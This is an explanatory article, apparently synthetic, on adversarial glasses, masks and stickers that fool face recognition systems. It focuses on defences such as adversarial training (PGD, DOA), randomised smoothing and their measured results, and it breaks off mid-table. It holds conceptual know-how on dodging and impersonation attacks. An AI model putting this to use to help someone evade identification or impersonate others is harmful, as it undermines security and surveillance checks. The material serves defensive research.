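# Defences against adversarial masks and glasses in face recognition: adversarial training, input preprocessing and digital replacement of the worn item

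## What are adversarial masks and glasses, and what must a defence achieve?

Face recognition software identifies people from images of their faces. Phones use it to unlock, airports and banks use it to check identities, and surveillance systems use it to look for known people in camera footage. An adversarial accessory is a worn item, such as a mask or a pair of glasses, with a pattern computed to make the software fail to recognise the wearer or mistake them for someone else. To a bystander, it may look like garish eyewear or one of the printed cloth masks that became common during the COVID-19 pandemic.

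Operators can defend against these attacks in two main ways. They can retrain the recogniser on images that contain adversarial patterns (adversarial training), or they can alter the image before it reaches the recogniser, for instance by smoothing, blanking out or repainting the worn item (input preprocessing).

### From camera to decision

*Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021) divides a fully automated face recognition system into five steps. A camera records frames. A face detector cuts the faces out of each frame. An alignment step shifts and scales each cut-out so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit at standard positions. A neural network then turns the aligned image into an embedding, a list of numbers (128 in one network discussed below, 4,096 in another). Finally, the software compares this embedding with its templates, the stored embeddings of enrolled people, and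 declares a match with the closest one only if their similarity exceeds a preset threshold.

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Training arranges the embeddings so that images of one person lie close together and images of different people lie further apart.

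Suppose that a door opens for one enrolled person, Anna. All the scores in this table are invented.

| At the camera | Similarity to Anna's template | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, bare face | 0.72 | opens | opens | opens |
| Anna, plain mask | 0.45 | miss | opens | opens |
| Anna, adversarial mask | 0.12 | miss | miss | opens |
| Anna's sister | 0.33 | stays shut | stays shut | false acceptance |
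| Ben, a stranger | 0.14 | stays shut | stays shut | false acceptance |
| Ben, glasses computed to mimic Anna | 0.52 | stays shut | false acceptance | false acceptance |

At a threshold of 0.40, the door works well for ordinary visitors, but the adversarial mask causes a miss because it lowers Anna's score to a stranger's level. The operator could lower the threshold to 0.10 to recognise her again, but then Ben gets in too. Raising it to 0.60 keeps Ben out even with his special glasses, but locks Anna out whenever she wears an ordinary mask. Moving the threshold trades misses against false acceptances, and no threshold in the table gives the correct result in every row.

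When Zolfi and colleagues drew plain masks onto photographs of 100 people, the average similarity to each person's bare-faced template fell from 0.73 to between 0.40 and 0.43. So a good part of an adversarial mask's effect comes simply from covering half the face.

### Why a small patterned area is enough

A pair of frames can outweigh a whole face partly because the embedding has no separate sections for the eyes, chin and forehead. Each layer of the network combines the outputs of the layer before, so a change in one region can affect every number in the embedding.

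The other part is how changes add up. A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and sums the results. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues cite earlier research to explain that slight changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in that sum. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and every input changes by 0.01. If the changes have random signs, most of them cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.03. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the sum moves by 1. This is why a randomly coloured pattern usually has far less effect than a computed one.

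Researchers developed this account for faint changes spread over an entire image, and it remains a conjecture, though a widely held one. It extends fairly naturally to accessories. The frames in the 2016 experiments covered about 6.5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, or some 3,260 pixels, and the attacker can choose their colours freely. In *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing face recognition systems, Tong, Chen and colleagues limited whole-image attacks to 8 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel but allowed accessories the full range. Averaged over the whole image, full-range changes to 6.5% of the pixels amount to as much as 16 or 17 steps per pixel, about twice the limit for the whole-image attacks.

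Tong and colleagues write the attacker's problem in a general form:

maximise over δ: ℓ( S(x + M·δ), y ), with δ ∈ Δ.

Here x is the photograph, y the wearer's true identity, S the recognition system and ℓ a measure of its error. The pattern is δ, and Δ is the set of patterns the attacker may use. M is a grid of ones and zeros, with ones only where the item sits, so the pattern doesn't change the face. The attacker looks for the colouring of the item that makes the system's error as large as possible.

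### Kinds of attack and kinds of system

The formula above describes dodging, in which the wearer wants not to be recognised. In impersonation, the wearer wants to be recognised as a specific other person, so the attacker minimises the distance to that person instead. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* that dodging is easier because it succeeds with any wrong answer.

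Adversarial patterns also differ in how many people they are meant to work for. A tailor-made pattern suits one person or even one image, whereas a universal pattern, like the printed fabric mask of Zolfi and colleagues, should work for any wearer. In simulated tests on a recogniser called VGGFace, Tong and colleagues found that glasses patterns computed for single photographs achieved dodging 99% of the time, but only 23% of the time when 20 photographs had to share one pattern. The rate for masks fell less, from 100% to 56%, presumably because masks offer more area for the pattern.

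A white-box attacker knows the model's internals. A black-box attacker does not, and so often computes a pattern on a substitute model and relies on transfer, the tendency of a pattern that misleads one network to mislead others. On the same VGGFace system, glasses computed with full knowledge of the model succeeded in 99% of cases, and glasses computed without knowledge of its design or training data succeeded in 23%.

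That system was closed-set, meaning that it chose among the identities in its training data. An open-set system compares embeddings, as in the door example, and can handle people who joined after training. When Tong and colleagues ran the no-knowledge glasses attack on an open-set version of VGGFace, 79% of dodging attempts succeeded. The two tests used different photographs and training sets, so the type of system may not explain the whole difference, but the open-set systems were also more vulnerable to most of the other attacks they tried. This is possibly because a dodger facing an open-set system only has to push the similarity score below the threshold, while in a closed-set system some other identity has to score highest. Success on a closed-set recogniser therefore doesn't show that a defence would work on an open-set one, which is the kind a growing company would use on its door.

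### The printed glasses of 2016 and 2019

In 2016 Sharif and colleagues presented their glasses as a new class of attack that a person could carry out physically and without attracting notice. They trained two closed-set networks, one to recognise ten people and one to recognise 143. Both could recognise three of the researchers, who then wore glasses printed with patterns computed with white-box access. The three stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept neutral expressions and moved their heads slightly.

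Without the glasses, the networks classified every image of the three wearers correctly. With them, the larger network misclassified every image, and the smaller one misclassified 100%, 97% and 80% of the three wearers' images. The third wearer's attack had at first failed completely. He was the only one of the ten people in the training data who wore glasses, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. His attack succeeded only with larger frames that covered 10% of the image.

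Impersonation was less consistent. Four of the six pairings of wearer and target succeeded on 88% to 100% of images, and the other two on about 16%. A 16% success rate is enough against a system that allows repeated attempts, but of little use against one that locks after a few.

Sharif and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold on the probability that the network assigned to an identity. On the ten-person network, a threshold of 0.85 removed all false acceptances among ordinary images and still accepted 92% of genuine ones. It cut the success rate of one impersonation from 88% to 48% and of another from 88% to 75%, and it stopped the third, which had worked on only 16% of images. On the larger network, a threshold of 0.90 stopped the other weak impersonation, but the remaining two still succeeded on every image. Removing the last false acceptances on that network would have meant rejecting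 59% of genuine images. They also tested the commercial service Face++, without access to its model and altering only digital images. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) described their next version in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*. They trained a generative network, which produces images, to make glasses patterns that both misled a recogniser and resembled real eyewear. They tested printed glasses on the same three authors, this time against four closed-set networks of two designs. Dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames on average, compared with 67% for the 2016 method in the same tests, and impersonation succeeded in 70%, compared with 31%.

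Nearly all the improvement in the average dodging rate came from one wearer, the first author, for whom the older method failed entirely on three of the four networks. For the other two wearers, the older method already reached about 95%. The impersonation average leaves out failures, since the team picked a new target whenever an attempt failed and in one case tried four targets. The 2019 work did establish that the attack could survive changes it had struggled with before, particularly changes of lighting. It also showed that the glasses need not be made for a specific wearer. In a digital test, the researchers computed patterns from 100 people's photographs and produced sets of ten pairs with which 92% to 94% of the remaining people could dodge recognition, though they chose the best ten with hindsight. Between 20% and 52% of the printed attacks that had worked on one network design also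 worked on another.

People may not detect such glasses either. In an online study, 301 participants judged 47% of the generated patterns to be real designs, compared with 61% of the genuine ones.

### What to ask of a defence

The obvious way to judge a defence is by how much recognition it restores. This is often measured by the recognition rate, the share of frames with a detected face in which the system recognises the right person. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, which is usually the share of those frames in which the system fails to do so. The recognition rate excludes frames without a detected face, so a good evaluation also includes how often detection failed. The highest rate a defence can fairly be expected to reach is the rate for a plain item of the same shape, because removing the pattern does not restore the part of the face that the item covers.

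How much recognition a defence must restore depends on the use. Zolfi and colleagues also measure identification per person, counting someone as identified once the system has recognised them in a set number of frames within a short window. A defence that restores recognition in three frames out of ten may well be enough for a surveillance camera that watches someone cross a hall, but it would frustrate people at a turnstile.

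A defence must also work well for people who are not attacking the system. Almost everyone who passes a camera wears nothing adversarial, so a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary faces by one percentage point adds 100 errors for every 10,000 passers-by, perhaps with no attacker among them. False acceptances matter as well, because a defence can appear to restore recognition simply by raising all match scores, which achieves no more than lowering the threshold would. Evaluations should therefore compare systems at a fixed false acceptance rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. Tong and colleagues fixed it at one in a thousand for their open-set tests. Computing demands also matter. Retraining takes a lot of computation once per model, while preprocessing adds work and delay to every frame.

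The hardest requirement for a defence is to hold against attacks it was not designed for. These include other items, other patterns and, most importantly, adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In their 2019 paper, Sharif and colleagues trained a detector to flag adversarial images, and it made no errors on 20 people it had not seen in training. They then made an adaptive attack by computing glasses to mislead the detector and the recogniser together. In digital tests, every dodging attempt succeeded, as did 90% to 100% of impersonation attempts. Tong and colleagues also conclude that a defence's success depends heavily on the type of item and the design of the network, and that tests should vary both.

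### Simulated and printed accessories

In most tests of defences, researchers draw the mask or glasses onto digital photographs, which is much faster than printing the item and photographing people wearing it. These simulated attacks are usually harder to defend against than physical ones, because the pattern reaches the recogniser exactly as the attacker computed it.

An adversarial pattern degrades when it is printed, worn and photographed. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists colour errors from the printer, noise from the devices, and distortion from lighting, shadow, rotation and bending. In the 2016 study, faint changes over a whole face needed to alter each pixel by only 1.7 on average to mislead the networks, whereas printing and scanning alone introduced an average error of 22.9. Accessory patterns are bolder and survive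 better, but they also lose some of their effect. Impersonation of random targets against the ten-person network succeeded every time in digital images, but on only 16% to 88% of images with printed glasses.

Tong and colleagues treat robustness to simulated accessories as a lower bound on robustness to physical ones, because the digital attacker works under fewer constraints and a defence should do at least as well against the printed version. The argument holds if the defence works equally well on both kinds of image. That is a reasonable assumption for a retrained recogniser, but a preprocessing defence that must first find the edge of a mask may do so more easily on a cleanly drawn mask than on creased fabric in bad light, so the simulated test could overstate its robustness.

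Most tests of printed attacks take place under controlled conditions. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites 26 attack studies that used laboratory set-ups and four that tested complete systems, such as phones, in uncontrolled surroundings.

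## How does adversarial training work, and does it stop adversarial glasses?

Adversarial training changes only the recogniser, leaving the camera, the face detector and the photograph as they are. Developers repeatedly attack the recogniser during training, and after each attack they adjust it so that the same attack would work less well. Whether the finished recogniser withstands adversarial glasses depends mostly on the kind of attack the developers use in training.

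### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the average error on the training photographs as small as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead minimised the error on the worst altered version of each photograph:

min over θ: E [ max over δ ∈ Δ: ℓ( S_θ(x + δ), y ) ].

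The symbols have the same meanings as in the attacker's problem above, so Δ is again the set of changes that the attacker may make. The new symbols are θ, the network's weights, and E, the average over all training photographs.

The inner step (max) looks for the change to a photograph that raises the error the most, as an attacker would. The outer step (min) adjusts the weights to reduce that worst error. Suppose one setting of the weights gives an average error of 0.1 on unaltered photographs and 4.0 on their worst altered versions, while another gives 0.3 and 0.9. Ordinary training would select the first setting, and adversarial training the second. This hypothetical example shows why a robust network often does somewhat worse on ordinary images.

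If the worst error is small for a photograph, no change in Δ can mislead the network about it, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside Δ, and it holds only if the inner step finds the worst change. For a large network, the worst change is too hard to compute exactly, so developers use an approximation.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts with the gradient of the error with respect to the image, which tells the attacker, for each colour value of each pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error. PGD moves every value by a small fixed step in the harmful direction, pulls back any value that has strayed beyond the allowed limit, and repeats:

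x_{t+1} = Proj( x_t + α · sign( ∇ℓ( S_θ(x_t), y ) ) ).

Here x_t is the image after t rounds, α is the step size, ∇ℓ is the gradient, and Proj is the pulling back. (The word "descent" is a little confusing, since the attack climbs towards a higher error.)

Settings in the glasses tests below include a limit of 8 brightness steps out of 255, a step size of 2 and seven rounds. With these settings, a value that starts at 120 goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128 if the gradient keeps pointing upwards, and then stays at 128. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and PGD changes them all at once. The developers then train the network on the altered photograph with the correct name, updating the weights in the usual way. They have to run the attack again for the next batch because the network has changed.

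Adversarial training with seven rounds of PGD takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each weight update needs seven extra gradient calculations. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) still lists the extra computation among the method's drawbacks, along with its weakness against kinds of attack that were not part of the training.

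To test how close PGD comes to the worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The final errors clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would also be robust to any other attack that relies on gradients. Even so, their networks were far from fully robust to the attack they modelled. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks were more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits but only 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

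### A faint change everywhere or a strong change in one place

Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel in the image by up to a small limit, ε. This limit suits an attacker who tampers with a digital file and doesn't want anyone to notice, but not one who wears adversarial glasses, whose frames can be any colour. When ε is 8, a black pixel can only become slightly less black, so training never includes a pattern like the one on the glasses.

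Developers can't fix this by raising ε to 255. Δ would then contain every possible image, including photographs of other people, so the model would have to give the same picture several different names. In practice, training can fail at much smaller values of ε.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik measured how much this mismatch matters in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019, published at a conference in 2020). They adapted the VGGFace network to distinguish ten public figures, using 300 to 500 photographs of each. The undefended network recognised 98.94% of the 470 test photographs. They then drew the glasses frames from the 2016 study by Sharif and colleagues onto the photographs, covering 6.5% of the pixels, and computed white-box dodging patterns inside the frames. They varied the strength of the attack from 0 to 300 rounds of computation. They computed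 new patterns for each defended network, so no defence could appear effective merely because the attacker was unfamiliar with it.

Standard adversarial training did poorly. The most robust versions used an ε of 8 and recognised fewer than 40% of the photographs under strong attacks and fewer than 70% of photographs without any glasses. Wu and colleagues call the latter a drop of about 20%, but compared with 98.94% it is a loss of at least 28 percentage points. Running PGD for 50 rounds instead of 7 during training made almost no difference. With an ε of 16, training made no progress.

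They also tried curriculum adversarial training, which begins with a small ε and doubles it in stages. This let them train with an ε as high as 32 and preserved more accuracy on clean photographs (96% at an ε of 8 and 81% at 32), but the networks were far less robust to the glasses.

Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, repeated the comparison with the same ten people. Their model, trained with standard adversarial training at an ε of 16, kept 97.3% accuracy on clean photographs, so the heavy loss that Wu and colleagues saw is probably avoidable. But its accuracy under the strongest glasses attack was 36.6%, again below 40%.

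Randomised smoothing, the other established defence that Wu and colleagues tested, did even worse. The system makes many copies of a photograph, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent answer:

g(x) = the identity c that maximises P( f(x + η) = c ), with η ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here f is the original network, η is the noise and σ sets its strength. The heavy random noise is meant to drown out a faint computed change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that the smoothed answer cannot change as long as the total alteration, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, stays below a certain size. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects, they guaranteed correct answers for 49% of images against alterations smaller than 0.5, on a scale where each colour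 value runs from 0 to 1.

That is a very small alteration, equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by half its range. The glasses cover about 3,260 pixels with three colour values each. If the pattern shifts each value by 30% of its range, the alteration measured the same way is about 30, or some 60 times as large, so it is not surprising that smoothing failed. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies of each photograph at three noise levels, and accuracy was below 20% even under fairly weak glasses attacks and often close to zero under strong ones.

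These defences may have failed because faint changes to the whole image are too hard for a network to learn from, or because what the network learns from them doesn't help against glasses. Wu and colleagues' other tests favour the second explanation, since both defences worked against the whole-image attacks they were built for. Against changes of up to 8 brightness steps, curriculum training at that limit raised accuracy from 0% to 69%. Against changes with a total size of 3, smoothing raised accuracy from 3% to 83%.

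### Training on the worst rectangle

Wu and colleagues therefore kept the min-max formula and replaced the set of changes. They reasoned that glasses, stickers and most other physical attacks have one thing in common, which is that they cover part of the object. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion has to keep the covering small, but has a lot of freedom over its shape and position. So they let their imaginary attacker place one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the photograph and fill it with almost any colours. They call adversarial training on such images Defence against Occlusion Attacks, or DOA. For each training photograph, it works as follows:

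1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the photograph, five pixels at a time, and calculate the network's error at each position.
2. Fix the rectangle at the position with the highest error.
3. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle, for 30 or 50 rounds.
4. Train the network on the result, with the correct name attached.

The rectangle measured either 100 by 50 or 70 by 70 pixels, about 10% of the image either way. PGD could change each colour value by up to 127.5 levels, enough to reach any colour from mid-grey. The simulated attacker tries to cause any error, so the developers don't have to guess whom a real attacker might want to impersonate.

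Training on rectangles presumably helps against glasses because a network that keeps losing its most useful region to a misleading pattern has to rely more on the rest of the face. In the examples that Wu and colleagues print, the search placed the rectangle over the eyes or the upper lip, where it also made the face harder for a person to recognise. If this explanation is right, the exact outline of the covering should matter less than its size and position. The researchers did find that changing the shape of the training rectangle had little effect on robustness to the glasses, provided that they ran PGD for enough rounds.

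The grey rectangle in step 1 saves computation. Running PGD at every position and keeping the most harmful result would be more thorough, but a 70 by 70 rectangle fits into the photograph in 961 positions on the five-pixel grid, and each would need 30 or 50 gradient calculations. With the grey rectangle, each position needs only one forward pass through the network. Li and Ji object that the most harmful position for a grey rectangle may not be the most harmful one for the finished pattern, so the training attack could be weaker than it looks.

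Even the grey search, which Wu and colleagues call exhaustive, is slow. They also tried a faster, gradient-guided version, which calculates the gradient of the error once for the whole photograph, adds up its squared values inside each possible rectangle, and tests the grey rectangle only at the 30 positions with the highest totals. This version is cruder because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, while the rectangle replaces the pixel altogether. Li and Ji timed both versions on the 470 test photographs. Computing the attacks took 249 seconds with the exhaustive search, 129 seconds with the gradient-guided one, and 108 seconds with PGD and no search.

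### Results on the glasses

Wu and colleagues published their glasses results as graphs, so any number taken from them is approximate. DOA was clearly ahead of standard adversarial training and randomised smoothing at all but the weakest attacks, and the exhaustive search gave slightly better results than the gradient-guided one. Tong and colleagues later put the improvement at 80%, which must mean percentage points, since the undefended network was down to almost nothing. Li and Ji's repetition gives exact figures:

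| Accuracy on the ten-person test | No attack | 100 rounds | 200 rounds | 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 97.3% | 37.7% | 36.9% | 36.6% |
| DOA, gradient-guided search | 99.2% | 85.3% | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| DOA, exhaustive search | 99.0% | 89.8% | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| Li and Ji's method | 99.6% | 96.5% | 94.7% | 94.9% |

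DOA stopped most simulated glasses in this setting without visibly reducing its accuracy on clean images. But its accuracy under attack was still falling slowly between 200 and 300 rounds, so an attacker who ran more rounds might lower it somewhat further.

Li and Ji's own method addresses their objection to the grey rectangle. They train a second network, a generator, to produce both the pattern and its position from a photograph. The generator and the recogniser train in turns, one to cause errors and the other to avoid them. The generator takes 2.8 seconds to attack all 470 photographs. But Li and Ji trained for 1,000 passes through the face data, compared with five for DOA in the original study, so the whole process doesn't necessarily take less computation.

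### The square-patch test

Wu and colleagues also tested their networks on an adversarial patch, a square pattern that an attacker could print as a sticker. They computed it from 27 photographs, three of each of nine people, to make the network classify them as the tenth person. They then placed the patch on other photographs in random positions and orientations. The DOA rows below are for networks trained with 50 rounds of PGD.

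| Accuracy by share of the image covered | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.30% | 80.69% | 41.21% | 19.41% | 9.76% | 5.75% |
| Curriculum adversarial training, ε = 16 | 94.15% | 48.26% | 34.38% | 28.85% | 23.54% | 19.02% |
| Randomised smoothing, σ = 1 | 98.83% | 61.99% | 36.26% | 33.80% | 24.68% | 16.02% |
| DOA, 100 × 50, exhaustive | 99.30% | 98.72% | 97.83% | 97.18% | 81.24% | 24.19% |
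| DOA, 100 × 50, gradient-guided | 99.53% | 98.41% | 96.75% | 87.42% | 57.48% | 24.62% |
| DOA, 70 × 70, exhaustive | 99.41% | 98.37% | 97.29% | 96.53% | 63.23% | 44.14% |
| DOA, 70 × 70, gradient-guided | 98.83% | 97.51% | 96.31% | 93.82% | 92.19% | 31.34% |

With a training rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels and the exhaustive search, DOA kept almost all of its accuracy until the patch covered 15% of the image, 1.5 times the area of the rectangle. At 25%, when the patch measures 112 by 112 pixels, accuracy fell to 24.19%. Some of that loss may come from hiding so much of the face. DOA seems to protect against coverings up to a certain size, which the developer roughly sets by choosing the rectangle. The glasses cover 6.5% of the image, well below that limit.

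At 20% coverage, the exhaustive search did much better than the gradient-guided one with the 100 by 50 rectangle and much worse with the 70 by 70 rectangle. There is no obvious reason for this, so the 81.24% is probably due largely to chance in training. The results at 10% coverage seem more reliable, because the four versions are within two percentage points of each other.

Standard adversarial training could even do harm. With a patch covering 5% of the image, all eight versions that Wu and colleagues tried, with and without a curriculum, scored lower than the undefended network's 81%. The best reached 57%.

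The patch is a much weaker attack than the glasses. A patch covering 5% of the image left the undefended network with 81% accuracy, whereas glasses covering 6.5% left it with almost none. The glasses pattern is made for one photograph and a fixed position, but a single patch has to work on many people and in any position. DOA's 97.83% against the patch is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles glasses, and the 82% to 86% in Li and Ji's test is a better guide.

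DOA gives no protection against faint changes to the whole image. When changes were limited to 8 brightness steps, every version that Wu and colleagues tested recognised nobody, just like the undefended network. This weakness matters for a service that accepts uploaded photographs, but not for a camera at a door, since nobody can wear such a change. Tong and colleagues also found that DOA fails against adversarial masks.

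### What ten people and drawn-on glasses can show

These experiments show that a network can learn to recognise a face despite a strong misleading pattern around the eyes, and that its success depends on which attack is used in training. The comparison between training attacks is fair because all the networks had the same design, used the same ten people and faced the same attack in testing, but it is less useful for predicting how a real system would perform.

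The gap between the two kinds of search under the strongest glasses attack is 19 of the 470 test photographs, so it could easily be larger or smaller with other pictures. More importantly, the system only had to choose among ten people, each of whom appeared hundreds of times in its training data. In a gallery of thousands, each face has many more similar faces, and a smaller change to the image might be enough to alter the result. The protection also may not carry over from this closed-set system to an open-set one.

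The preserved clean accuracy may not carry over either. Wu and colleagues also trained DOA networks to recognise 16 kinds of traffic sign. The undefended network classified 98.7% of clean images correctly, while the DOA networks classified between 87% and 98% correctly, depending on the settings. The face network may have kept its accuracy because the ten familiar faces were easy to tell apart.

The researchers drew all the glasses digitally and, like Tong and colleagues, consider their results a lower bound on robustness to printed ones. But that argument concerns only the strength of the attack. With a real camera, shadows, blur and turned heads also make faces harder to recognise, and may lower accuracy regardless of the pattern on the glasses.

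### Tests from 2024 to 2026

Later work has done little to fill these gaps. Wang and colleagues' 2024 survey of physical attacks on face recognition still gives DOA as its example of adversarial training. Kilany and Mahfouz's table of common defences lists two adversarial training studies, both of which used digits or everyday objects rather than faces.

Developers have applied standard adversarial training to open-set face recognition. *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark and software library for measuring the robustness of face recognition, provides several models trained this way. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports a test of these models against digital attacks on a standard set of face photographs. One of the attacks, a black-box method called ZOO, succeeded less than 4% of the time. This shows that adversarial training can work in a system that compares embeddings, but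 none of the attacks involved accessories.

The most direct later test of DOA gave a much worse result. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, applied it to ArcFace, an open-set recogniser that decides whether two photographs show the same person. They used 3D computer models of faces and adversarial patches, including glasses, that covered 8% of the image. DOA lowered the share of correct decisions on clean images from 89% to 80%. White-box impersonation still succeeded in 90% to 97% of cases, and white-box dodging in 67% to 96%, depending on the attack method. DOA helped more against attackers who could only query the system and observe its answers, reducing their impersonation success from 100% to between 17% and 35%.

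This result is a serious warning about DOA, but it doesn't quite refute it. Yang and colleagues trained DOA with only ten rounds of PGD and a step size of 2, so no colour value could change by more than 20. Wu and colleagues had allowed more than six times as much change, and had found that the number of rounds matters. The attackers' patterns were probably far stronger than any used in training. When Yang and colleagues applied DOA to a classifier of scanned objects, with settings adapted to that task, white-box attacks succeeded only about 7% of the time. That classifier was closed-set, like the one in the original DOA tests. The weak training and the switch to an open-set system could each explain the poor result on faces, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

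Yang and colleagues propose a defence in which the system moves its camera around the person and combines up to 16 views before deciding. They train it partly on adversarial patches computed in advance. In simulation, white-box impersonation succeeded in 1% to 7% of cases and white-box dodging in 1% to 14%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 89%. When the researchers moved the camera at random and combined the views with an ordinary recogniser, the strongest white-box impersonation attack still succeeded 77% of the time, so extra views weren't enough without training. The method would also need a moving camera or several cameras, and most doors and phones have a single fixed one.

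## Does adversarial training protect against accessories it was not trained on?

DOA uses patterned rectangles in training, and in the ten-person tests it also stopped most simulated glasses. But an attacker could also wear a mask or stickers, or face an infrared camera. Tests of these cases have given weaker results, some of which are hard to explain.

### Glasses, stickers and masks on five networks

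Tong and colleagues ran the broadest test. They used DOA to retrain five recognisers (VGGFace, FaceNet and three versions of ArcFace with different numbers of layers) and attacked each with three kinds of simulated accessory. All five began as open-set recognisers trained on large public collections of faces. The researchers made them closed-set by adding a final layer for 100 people, with 150 training photographs of each person. They tested on one further photograph per person, so an attack success rate of 24% means that 24 of the 100 people escaped recognition.

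The glasses had the same outline as those in the 2016 study. The stickers were rectangles on the cheeks and forehead, which matter less for recognition than the area around the eyes. Together, the stickers covered about 20% of the image.

Tong and colleagues used a coarser pattern for the masks because fine detail can't be printed on cloth. The attacker chooses the colours in an 8-by-16 grid. The software enlarges the grid to 80 by 160 pixels, splits it down the middle and tilts each half in perspective so that the mask appears to wrap around the face. The attacker controls only 384 numbers (three for each of 128 colours), compared with about 9,800 for the glasses.

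Before retraining with DOA, an attacker with full knowledge of the network could dodge recognition with adversarial glasses, stickers or masks in 94% to 100% of cases. Afterwards, masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks. The retrained VGGFace recognised more than 70% of people in adversarial glasses or stickers but was very vulnerable to masks. On FaceNet, retraining cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24% but helped considerably less against glasses and stickers.

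The retraining test covered only dodging, and apparently only attackers who could inspect the network. Masks computed without any knowledge of the target network succeeded in just 26% to 30% of cases against the five closed-set networks, even when these were undefended. Such masks succeeded in 67% and 62% of cases against open-set versions of VGGFace and FaceNet, so keeping the model secret gives those systems little protection.

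*RADAP* (2023) describes a later defence that uses a separate network to locate the patterned patch, and reports tests on patch shapes, attacker goals, recognisers and attack methods not used in training. Adversarial training is still rarely tested this broadly.

### Are masks simply too large?

Size is the most obvious explanation for the failure against masks. Before the software fits it to the face, the colour grid measures 80 by 160 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, about 25% of the area. In Wu and colleagues' patch test, the DOA networks' accuracy also fell sharply once the patch reached that size. Size would also explain why the retrained VGGFace coped with the glasses and stickers but failed against the larger masks.

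Size can't be the whole explanation, because the retrained FaceNet withstood the largest of the three items better than the two smaller ones. Tong and colleagues conclude only that the defence's effect depends heavily on the kind of pattern and on the network. The other explanations below are inferences that nobody seems to have tested.

One possible explanation is that the training rectangles landed in different places. DOA searches for the most harmful position, which may vary from network to network. *RobFR* mapped which parts of a face several leading recognisers relied on, and the maps differed even for the same photograph. If FaceNet relies mainly on the nose and mouth, most of its rectangles would have landed there and prepared it for masks rather than glasses. VGGFace may have been trained more often with the eyes covered. Recording the rectangles' positions during training would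 easily check this.

The coarseness of the masks may also matter. The patterns in DOA's rectangles can change from one pixel to the next, whereas the masks are made of blocks about ten pixels wide. A network could learn to ignore fine speckle and still be misled by large areas of colour. This would help explain the failures on four of the networks, but it makes the success on FaceNet even more puzzling.

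FaceNet's 24% could also understate how vulnerable the network still is. A white-box attack follows the network's gradients, and retraining sometimes distorts these so that the attack fails to find effective patterns that still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking and can check for it by trying masks computed on a different network. If those succeeded more often than the white-box masks, the low figure would be due more to the weakness of the attack than to the defence.

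Chance in the choice of test photographs is a less likely explanation. With 100 photographs, a rate of 24% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so it is still far below 70%. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because the DOA networks in the patch test differed so much from one another at 20% coverage. Whatever the cause, an operator can't assume that a network that withstands adversarial glasses will also withstand masks, or that DOA will protect one network as well as it protected another.

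### Glasses under infrared light

Some widely used systems, including Apple's Face ID and Microsoft's Windows Hello, photograph the face in near-infrared light, just beyond the visible range. Infrared cameras work in the dark, and their images vary less with the lighting. They also record one brightness value per pixel instead of three colour values, so an attacker has fewer numbers to alter. It therefore seemed plausible that these systems would be harder to fool.

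Cohen and Sharif tested this in *Accessorize in the Dark* (2023), using the glasses that Sharif had helped introduce in 2016. Their system compared an infrared photograph with a gallery of ordinary photographs, one for each of 361 people, and picked the person whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity. It always named someone, so a wearer trying to avoid recognition succeeded whenever another person in the gallery scored higher.

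They tested DOA by using it to retrain LightCNN-DVG, their most accurate infrared network, for ten passes through the data. Its accuracy on ordinary infrared photographs fell only slightly, from 99.80% to 99.56%. They then used white-box access to each network to compute new glasses for it, with frames covering 8% of the image.

| Attack success with glasses | Undefended | After DOA |
|---|---|---|
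| Dodging, simulated | 100% | 100% |
| Impersonation, simulated | 91% | 53% |
| Dodging, printed | 30 of 30 photographs | 29 of 30 |
| Impersonation, printed | 29 of 30 photographs | 11 of 30 |

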